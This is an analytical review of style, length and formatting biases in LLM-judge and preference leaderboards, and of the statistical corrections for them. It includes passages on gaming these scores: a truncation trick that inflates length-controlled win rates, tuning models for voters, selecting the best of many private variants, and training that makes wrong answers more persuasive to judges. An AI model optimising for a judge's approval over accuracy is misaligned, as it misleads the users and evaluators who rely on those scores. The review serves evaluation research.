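The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how people would react to the same changes. Users might well dislike a rude assistant more than one that makes a mistake they don't notice. Feuer and colleagues argue that sarcasm is only a minor failure of helpfulness, while a wrong answer is a serious failure of honesty. This is a reasonable view of what alignment should mean, but Arena-Hard's judge is supposed to predict human preferences, and it could predict them well and still produce these numbers. The experiment does show that, at least with this judge, a model could put a false claim in every answer and lose little of its score.

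Another test suggests that judges don't reward everything that looks impressive. Feuer and colleagues added references to answers to make them seem more authoritative. The score fell by 49% when the references were listed at the end and by 48% when they were cited throughout the text. GPT-4o mini often called the references unnecessary.

### Tests with newer judges

Later experiments fill some of these gaps, though none repeats the comparison of sarcasm with errors. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) provides a small human baseline for formatting, one aspect of style. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks markdown minus the share on which it picks prose.

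| Judge | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. With only 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of well over ten points, so the gap between judges and humans is convincing for the judges near 97% but much less so for those near 73%. Because GPT-4o differs so much from the other judges, switching judges could by itself change a benchmark's ranking. Soumik found that answer order had hardly any effect (at most 0.04), so this older bias, which was severe in the GPT-4 of 2023, seems to have faded while the preference for markdown persists.

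The same dataset includes answers padded to almost three times their length. Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones. When Soumik cut off the end of a complete answer, all five judges picked the complete one at least 88% of the time. Preferring the longer answer is therefore sometimes correct, which complicates any use of regression to remove the effect of length from a win rate.

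Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, varied content as well as style. They took research ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one in 15 ways. Some versions changed only the presentation, for instance with an overconfident tone or a promise that the idea would transform the field. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. A judge then scored each version separately.

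Averaged over four general-purpose judges, the version with more substance got the higher score in only 50% of pairs. When a sound idea in plain language was paired with a weak one in persuasive language, the sound idea scored higher 55% of the time. Ties count as failures, so a judge that couldn't tell the difference would score below 50%. The judges differed widely on the pairs that set substance against style. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the four, favoured the sound idea 90% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 12%. Without Llama the average rises from 55% to 70%, so the claim that LLM judges prefer style to substance holds for only some judges on this test.

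The measure of sensitivity to style is the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and that of a neutral paraphrase. Because the differences are absolute, random variation in the judge's scores counts as sensitivity, and a positive value doesn't show which style the judge prefers. Clarity scores changed the most, but a change in presentation can legitimately make an idea more or less clear. Human annotators also found that the rewriting didn't always preserve quality. They judged 90% of the style-only pairs they checked to be of equal quality, falling to 82.5% for the most heavily hyped versions.

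A judge can also seem unaffected by style because it gives everything the same score. OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to review scientific papers, had a style sensitivity of only 0.078 in one setting, but it never scored the more substantial idea higher. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that experiments with surface edits test only whether a judge ignores what it should ignore. A good test also needs edits that ought to change the verdict. Feuer and colleagues included both kinds, a strength of their design, but didn't match the two kinds in size.

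When Ji and colleagues told the judge to watch out for style, the two averages rose only from 50% and 55% to 55% and 57%. A separately trained model that labelled the style of each idea for the judge raised them to 76% and 90%. However, Ji and colleagues trained this model for these kinds of rewriting, and it might not work as well on others.

All of these numbers depend on the prompt and the judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten reasoning models whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Changes in the design rarely affected how often the judges were right, but they had a large effect on leniency. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models shifted it by up to 56.1. The penalty for one false fact could therefore be much larger or smaller than 13% with another judge or prompt.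 *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that, in fairness tests, typos and informal spelling led judges to pick a side instead of withholding judgment, although the content was the same.

### What DPO did to correctness

SOS-Bench gives models separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety, without a preference judge. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 items in total. Feuer and colleagues used it to test Llama-3-8B after SFT on each of three datasets, and again after adding DPO with UltraFeedback. The table gives the scores before and after DPO, with the change in brackets.

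| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) |

The 95% confidence intervals on the single scores are ±0.5 for world knowledge, ±3.4 to ±3.6 for instruction following and ±0.3 for safety. If the errors before and after are independent, the changes have intervals of about ±0.7, ±5 and ±0.4. World knowledge therefore fell in all three cases by more than chance would explain. None of the changes in instruction following can be distinguished from zero. Safety clearly improved for Magpie, and the other two gains are too close to the margin to mean much.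 (An appendix table gives UltraChat's safety score after DPO as 46.8 instead of 48.5, which would turn its small gain into a loss.)

A paper that reported only Arena-Hard would have shown the Magpie model more than doubling its score. SOS-Bench also shows a large gain in safety, a small loss in world knowledge and no detectable change in instruction following. These results don't suggest that the judge rewarded style alone, because the model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard also had by far the largest gain in safety. However, three models are too few to establish a relationship.

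Comparing the datasets shows a much clearer reversal. Before DPO, the Tulu model beats the Magpie model on world knowledge, instruction following and safety, but scores only 4.3 on Arena-Hard against Magpie's 18.0. After DPO, Tulu still leads on all three measures, and Magpie's lead on Arena-Hard grows to 28 points. Feuer and colleagues propose that one model is better aligned than another if it is better on all three measures. By that rule, the Tulu data produce the better-aligned model, which is the opposite of the Arena-Hard ranking. They also found that, across SFT datasets in general, larger datasets produced higher scores on all three SOS-Bench measures but not on Arena-Hard.

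The SOS-Bench experiments also compared five methods of preference optimisation on the UltraChat model. The methods' ranking by Arena-Hard score is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by world knowledge, with a rank correlation of −0.9. But four of the five are within 0.8 points of one another on world knowledge, so most of that order could be chance. The fifth, ORPO, scored 23.6 and was the only method to beat the SFT checkpoint's 23.2. ORPO had also held up well in maths in the SimPO tables, but here its safety score fell by almost five points.

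What these results show about alignment depends on what the three scores measure. Feuer and colleagues use world knowledge as a stand-in for honesty, on the grounds that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. But a knowledgeable model can still deceive, and one that knows little can be honest by admitting it. The world knowledge category also includes maths, coding and reasoning puzzles, so a fall of 1.8 points need not mean that the model has forgotten any facts. The test format could contribute to the fall too. In one of their own checks, a Mistral-7B model averaged 14.1 with one chat template and 3.8 with another on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of tests included in SOS-Bench.

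About 85% of SOS-Bench's 152,380 items test safety, and 58,500 come from a single test of social bias, BBQ. The confidence intervals are consistent with pooling all the items in a category. If the scores were calculated that way, BBQ makes up 45% of the safety score. Instruction following has wide intervals because it has only 740 items. WMDP, a safety test that covers dangerous knowledge, is scored in reverse, so a model that answers fewer of its questions correctly gets a higher safety score.

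The loss of world knowledge probably had more to do with these recipes than with DPO itself. All three runs used an 8B model and the same preference data, and DPO raised GSM8K scores in the later Tülu 3 recipe.

### Correlations between leaderboards

Feuer and colleagues also checked whether preference and correctness benchmarks rank strong models the same way. They correlated the scores of eight top-performing models on two preference benchmarks, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, and two collections of tests with known answers, LiveBench and HELM.

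| Pair of benchmarks | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Benchmarks of the same kind correlate more strongly than benchmarks of different kinds, and the LLM judge's scores correlate less with the correctness tests than human votes do. Both patterns fit the view that an LLM judge measures something other than correctness. But eight models are too few to establish much. By the standard formula, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to almost 0.9, which includes the 0.81 between the two preference benchmarks. Picking only top models also tends to weaken correlations, because the differences between them are small. The abstract's claim that judges' preferences "do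 not correlate" with concrete measures is stronger than this table supports. Remeli and Hardt also found close agreement between judges' rankings and accuracy.

Feuer and colleagues ran another check that may be more informative about what Arena-Hard measures. They replaced its technical questions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The choice of baseline model and the wording of the judge's prompt affected the ranking more. If the judge were mainly checking facts, switching from programming to history should have rearranged at least some models, unless the models that knew more about one also knew more about the other. A consistent style of answering and general ability would both carry over between subjects, so the check doesn't show which one the judge was rewarding.

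## Correcting win rates for length and formatting: AlpacaEval 2 and the Arena leaderboard

Telling a judge to ignore style often doesn't work. Benchmark designers can instead leave the judge's verdicts unchanged and estimate statistically how much of a score came from style. Length is the obvious feature to start with because a program can count it and it has a large effect. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length alone, while Chatbot Arena's "style control" also covers three kinds of formatting. Both corrections change rankings, but neither can distinguish a padded answer from a more complete one.

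### How verbosity raises a raw win rate

Dubois and colleagues gave six models an extra instruction, either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as they could without omitting necessary information. One was GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval 2's baseline, so its ordinary answers score 50%. Against those answers, it won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be detailed. This 41-point difference in raw win rate is about twice the gain that SimPO brought in the Mistral-Instruct setting (14.7% to 34.8%).

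A longer answer covers more points, so it is more likely to include something the judge values. Any mistakes in the extra material do little to lower the score if the judge has no reference answer and doesn't notice them. The original AlpacaEval did not correct for the judge's known preference for longer answers, because the people who labelled its data had a similar preference. This became a problem once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, since developers could then raise a model's rank by making its answers longer.

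### The regression

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues use logistic regression, a standard way of predicting the probability of an outcome that either happens or doesn't. For a prompt x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b is

P = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the model's general advantage over the baseline, as in a Bradley-Terry fit. In the length term, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1, so a gap of three standard deviations has almost the same effect as a gap of two. In the prompt term, γ_x is the prompt's difficulty for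 the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the comparison. Accounting for variation between prompts makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ_x for each of the 805 prompts with a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 at the time. They then hold those values fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, choosing the values that best predict the judge's 805 preferences. Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the existing ones.

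The last step is to set the length term to zero and average the remaining prediction over all the prompts:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

Suppose that θ_m − θ_b = −0.5, φ_m = 1, and the prompt term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the model's predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.26), or 56.5%. If the answers were the same length, the length term would be zero and the predicted chance would be logistic(−0.5), or 37.8%.

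The estimate of φ depends on how the length difference between the model's answers and the baseline's varies across prompts. If a model wins more often where its answers are unusually long, the length term can account for that. But if its answers are longer than the baseline's by about the same amount on every prompt, the length feature is nearly constant, and the fit can't separate its effect from the model's general advantage. The fit also includes a small penalty on φ, which favours attributing wins to the general advantage, so a uniformly wordy model may get too little correction.

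### How well the correction works

In the table, each arrow runs from the raw win rate to the length-controlled one, both in per cent.

| Model | Told to be brief | Ordinary answers | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
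| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

The correction removes the effect of the instructions for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but much of it remains for Claude 2.1, whose corrected score still varies by 12 points, compared with 15 before. Claude 2.1's ordinary answers trail GPT-4's by five points on the corrected score, and instructing it to be detailed erases that gap. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model that tries to be thorough can write better answers and one that tries to be brief can omit something useful. Dubois and colleagues measure sensitivity to the instructions as a standard deviation relative to the score, and the correction lowers this figure from about 25% to 10%.

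The correction also brings the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rises from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues call the increase significant, but their bootstrap test gives a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. If the improvement is real, it suggests that the LLM judge favored longer answers more than the Arena's voters did. Even then, it would not show that the corrected ranking is free of length effects, because the Arena did not correct for length at the time.

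Correcting for length changed some models' win rates and ranks substantially. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, saw its win rate rise from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. In general, proprietary models gained and open models trained on preferences lost, which fits the suspicion that some open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

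The correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and keep only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model would then lose whenever its answer was short and win whenever the lengths matched, so a simple regression would attribute all the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. The penalty on φ, which is meant to prevent this, lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

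### CPO and DPO change places

In one of the SimPO settings, the correction reverses the order of two training methods. The table shows four of the nine methods that Meng and colleagues applied to Mistral-Instruct, with each method's rank among the nine in brackets.

| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 34.8% (1) | 32.1% (1) | 21.0% (2) |
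| CPO | 28.8% (2) | 23.8% (8) | 22.6% (1) |
| DPO | 24.9% (3) | 26.8% (3) | 16.3% (7) |
| R-DPO | 24.5% (7) | 27.3% (2) | 16.1% (9) |

CPO scores almost four points higher than DPO on raw win rate but three points lower when length is controlled, so either method could have been presented as an improvement on the other, depending on which score was reported. Both scores come from the same answers and verdicts, and they differ only because of the regression used to control for length. The correction lowered CPO's score and raised DPO's, so CPO's answers were probably longer than the baseline's and DPO's shorter.

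Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, and CPO ranks first on them, ahead even of SimPO. R-DPO, which adds a term to DPO intended to stop the model from learning to write longer answers, ranks second when length is controlled but last on Arena-Hard. MT-Bench doesn't distinguish CPO from DPO, since both score 6.3 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

With 805 prompts, each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so neither gap between CPO and DPO is much larger than chance could produce. CPO's fall from second place to eighth is harder to attribute to chance, because both ranks are calculated from the same verdicts.

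AlpacaEval 2's length correction compares the length of a model's answers with the baseline's, not with that of its own answers before training. SimPO made Gemma-2-9B's answers 17% longer, but they were still shorter than those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and the correction raised the trained model's score from 65.9% to 72.4%. A length-controlled win rate can therefore be higher than the raw one even when training has made the answers longer.

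### When the correction removes real quality

CPO's longer answers may have been better. The regression doesn't measure what the extra words contain, so it counts any advantage that comes with length as an effect of length.

Suppose that on half of the prompts, a model's answers are the same length as the baseline's and win 50% of the time. On the other half, the model adds a section and wins 80% of the time, so its raw win rate is 65%. If the prompts are otherwise alike and we ignore the small penalty on φ, the regression attributes the whole difference between the two halves to length, and the corrected win rate is 50%. The result is the same whether the added section is padding or a safety warning that the baseline omitted.

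LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced the Arena's style control, acknowledges the same weakness. It gives the example of a chain-of-thought explanation, in which a model works through a reasoning question step by step. The explanation could make the answer both longer and better, and a regression on past votes would attribute some of the improvement to length. LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena at the time, planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. Experiments that alter an answer's style, like those of Feuer and colleagues, come closer to a direct measurement if the content really stays the same. On questions with known answers, as in Remeli and Hardt's data, researchers can also check whether a style correction moves the ranking closer to a ranking by accuracy.

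The length-controlled win rate is better for testing whether a new training method did more than make answers longer, while the raw win rate directly measures which model's answers a judge would prefer as users will see them. Reporting both, along with the average answer length, lets readers see when the choice of score matters, as it does for CPO.

Unlike win rates, correctness scores don't need a correction for verbosity. On a maths test, the program checks only the final answer, so padding doesn't raise the score. Longer reasoning before the answer can raise accuracy by letting the model work through intermediate steps. The 7B Olmo 3 Think model, for instance, scored about eight points higher than its Instruct counterpart on MATH, though their training differed in other ways too. Readers also need to know the token limit, because truncation can lower accuracy sharply. If a model would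 solve 80% of the problems but the limit cuts off one in ten of its correct solutions before the final number, accuracy falls to 72%.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, while Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article based on a reading of individual comparisons, pointed to GPT-4o mini's heavy use of lists and line breaks and to Claude's habit of refusing slightly too many requests. LMSYS tested the part of this explanation that concerns style by adding four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the length of the answer in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

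P = logistic[β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4]

where β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values before putting it on a common scale. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1020, or 0.02). The published ranking uses the strengths β, with the style terms left out.

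Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time between otherwise equal models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the Arena's scale. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

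The table shows some of the changes in the overall ranking, in which several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

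The two small models fall and the Claude models rise, as critics of the ranking would have predicted. The changes are similar on a subset of harder prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini falls from fourth to eleventh. Length has the largest effect on votes overall, but Claude 3 Opus gains much more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length. A correction for length alone, like AlpacaEval's, would have missed most of Claude 3 Opus's disadvantage.

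The Arena's regression uses one set of style coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's uses a separate length coefficient for each. A developer can't easily distort a coefficient that depends on everyone's votes, so the truncation trick should be less effective. But sharing coefficients requires assuming that length and formatting help every model equally. If voters like one model's long answers because they are thorough and dislike another's because they ramble, an average coefficient gives the first model too much credit and the second too little.

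*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the correction to the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. Arena notes that the same limitation applies, since a positive tone may go together with better answers, in which case removing its effect also removes some of the effect of quality.

### Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025

Style control is harder when a model has been tuned for the people who vote. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, reproduced in Willison's blog post *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, claimed an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put that version in second place behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison first thought this was the released model's rank, then added a correction. The same announcement compared Maverick with DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding, so readers could easily assume that the preference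 score and the correctness scores came from the same model.

The released version of Meta's Maverick did much worse than the experimental version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. The Decoder reports that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth with style control switched on.

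Style control therefore moved the tuned model down three places, while 30 places separated it from the released one. Ranks are a crude measure, because a few points can span many places where scores are close, and the two versions may also have differed in ability. But if they differed mainly in style, the four length and formatting features captured little of the difference. Those features don't include enthusiasm, emojis or a chatty tone. The extension to emojis and sentiment covers some of these, but a developer who tunes a model on preferences can still find qualities that nobody measures.

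According to AI News, Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", and a spokesperson called it a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LM Arena". LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, added the released version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

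### Choosing the best of many variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. Developers could test several variants, see their scores and publish only the best one. The paper argues that this inflates scores, and recommends that the Arena publish every result and limit private variants, for instance to three at a time.

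LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. Part of the effect is luck, because even among equally good variants, the one with the highest score was probably lucky with its votes. LMArena puts this at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes for each variant, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equal variants scores about 14 points too high on average. Luck matters more with fewer votes. LMArena quotes a margin of ±27 points for one tested model, and with margins that wide, the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 28 points. LMArena notes that this advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after the release.

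If voters really like some variants more than others, picking the winner selects for whatever they like, including tone and formatting, and fresh votes will confirm the choice. LMArena argues that any sizeable boost must come from "substantial model improvements", and that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if "best" means best liked, but the chosen variant isn't necessarily more accurate than the others. Willison also objected that LMArena's first replies did not address the incentive to test many models and disclose only the best.

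The two sides also disagree about data, but by less than their main figures suggest. LMArena says the paper undercounts open models, putting them at 8.8% of the Arena's data against an official figure of 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. With models whose weights can be downloaded, such as Llama and Gemma, the paper's total is 38.6%. Both parties have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on it.

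Developers can also train on the Arena's data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That is fair, but the experiment is directly relevant to the many alignment papers that report Arena-Hard scores. The increase could come from a better assistant or from a closer match to the prompts and preferences behind one benchmark. In an extreme case, giving the same uninformative output to every prompt has achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks.

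### The leaderboard since then

The site is now called Arena and has changed several of its rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in after release. This addresses lucky votes but not the selection of models for what voters like.

Style control seems to have become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, when Arena set its leaderboard for search-based answers to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style had different effects there. Current Arena text scores are therefore probably not comparable with older ones such as Maverick's 1417, which had no style correction. In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections for votes from a new kind of comparison, in which two models take over a user's conversation with a single model. Voters favoured the answer on the left,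 and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage.

In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced a ranking that includes factual accuracy. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, it combines the preference score with the correctness of the claims in each answer, checked against credible sources online. It is off by default, and users turn it on under "Corrections". Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, so the factuality score adds information that the votes mostly lack. Style control uses only votes and counts of surface features, so it can't detect when a well-liked claim is false. But a model can rise in the combined ranking by becoming more accurate or just better liked, and readers can't tell which from its position alone.

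## When preference rankings match accuracy: five benchmarks re-judged

The SimPO and SOS-Bench comparisons measured judge scores and accuracy on different prompts, so the prompts could explain part of the disagreement. Remeli and Hardt (ICML 2026) used the same questions for both. They took five benchmarks with known answers, had LLM judges compare models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and checked whether the resulting ranking matched the ranking by accuracy. The two rankings matched closely on four of the five benchmarks, which is strong evidence that a judge's preferences can follow correctness. The SOS-Bench study compared different kinds of models and asked the judge different questions, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these.

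### The experiment

The five benchmarks were GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level questions), BIG-Bench Hard or BBH (varied reasoning tasks), and SimpleQA (short factual questions). A multiple-choice answer is often a single letter, which gives a judge no style to react to, so Remeli and Hardt removed the options and left out questions that make no sense without them, such as picking the odd one out. The accuracy figures still came from the multiple-choice versions. Any mismatch between the two formats would lower the agreement, so they consider their agreement figures conservative.

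The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. It saw a question and two answers, with a warning that either could be wrong, and was asked "which answer are you more confident in that it answers the question correctly". It could not call a tie. A Bradley-Terry fit then turned the verdicts into a ranking. The number of verdicts ranged from about 5,000 for GPQA Diamond to 115,000 for BBH.

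Remeli and Hardt excluded from their rankings models that gave too many unreadable answers or scored below a minimum accuracy. Whenever two models were within one percentage point of each other, they kept only one, which removed 22% of the models on average. On SimpleQA, they also discarded every comparison in which either model had declined to answer, leaving about 10,000 of the 27,500 possible comparisons.

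### How closely the rankings agree

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.8 means that the rankings disagree on the order of 10% of pairs. The table gives the results with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The pair counts follow from the number of models and the percentages in the paper.

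| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Pairs of models | Pairs out of order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 492 | 12 | 66 | 4 (6%) | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 351 | 26 (7.4%) | 0.85 |
| BBH | 4,583 | 13 | 78 | 6 (7.7%) | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 126 | 10 | 45 | 4 (8.9%) | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 11 | 55 | 11 (20%) | 0.60 |

The statistical method made little difference. Ranking by plain win rate gave an average tau of 0.77, compared with 0.79 for Bradley-Terry. On the two largest benchmarks, dropping the non-discriminative pairs mattered more, cutting the number of model pairs out of order from 26 to 12 on GSM8K and from six to three on BBH. The decomposition predicts an improvement, because the judge's leanings on non-discriminative pairs no longer affect the ranking.

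SimpleQA is the hardest test for this judge, because gpt-oss-20b answers only 4.9% of the questions correctly and was the least accurate of the ranked models. Remeli and Hardt compared its pairwise verdicts with direct grading, in which the same judge sees one answer at a time and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted, also without a reference answer. Direct grading put 38.2% of the model pairs in the wrong order, almost twice as many as the pairwise verdicts did. The next table shows the same comparison for other judges.

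| Judge | Pairwise, average tau | Direct, average tau | Pairwise, SimpleQA | Direct, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The close agreement in the headline results depends partly on the choice of judge. With Microsoft's phi-4 as judge, about a fifth of the model pairs on GSM8K and a quarter on GPQA Diamond were out of order. Both phi-4 and Google's Gemma did little better than chance on SimpleQA. Pairwise judging beat direct grading for three of the four judges that can answer few of SimpleQA's questions, but o3, which can answer 59.3% of them, did better by grading directly. Part of the pairwise advantage comes from the set-up, because the pairwise judges never had to assess an abstention.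 Phi-4's direct ranking was partly reversed, mainly because the model marked most abstentions as wrong answers.

### Why a poor grader can still rank well

Gemma's direct grades on SimpleQA were almost useless for measuring accuracy. It marked 91.3% of attempted answers correct, although even the best models were right only about half the time. But it rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models and only 1.2% to 2.2% of those from the three most accurate, so its grades still ranked the models fairly well.

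*LLMs Judging LLMs*, a theoretical paper from 2025, explains when this works: *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that for two-level grades such as right and wrong, a judge that behaves the same way towards every model is enough to recover the ranking. A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose a judge passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. A model's pass rate is then

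pass rate = f + (t − f) × accuracy

As long as a judge passes a larger share of correct answers than of incorrect ones, a more accurate model gets a higher pass rate, however lenient the judge is. If the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, a model with 60% accuracy passes 74% of the time and one with 65% accuracy passes 76%.

The argument fails if f differs between models. If the first model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so that the judge passes 60% of them instead of 50%, that model's pass rate rises to 78% and it overtakes the more accurate model. Preference optimisation could have this effect, since it trains a model to write answers that judges like.

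### Figures that don't add up

The paper's abstract gives a Spearman correlation above 0.9, and its introduction says that this holds across all five benchmarks. SimpleQA can't meet that standard. A distance of 20% means a tau of 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.6, and with 11 models this rules out a Spearman correlation of 0.9. Elsewhere the paper limits the claim to four benchmarks, which fits the other figures. The conference slides by Remeli and Hardt list a tau above 0.79 under "all benchmarks", but 0.79 is the average of the five. (The appendix also gives SimpleQA's tau as 0.56, as in the table of judges above. The difference from 0.6 amounts to one more pair of models out of order.)

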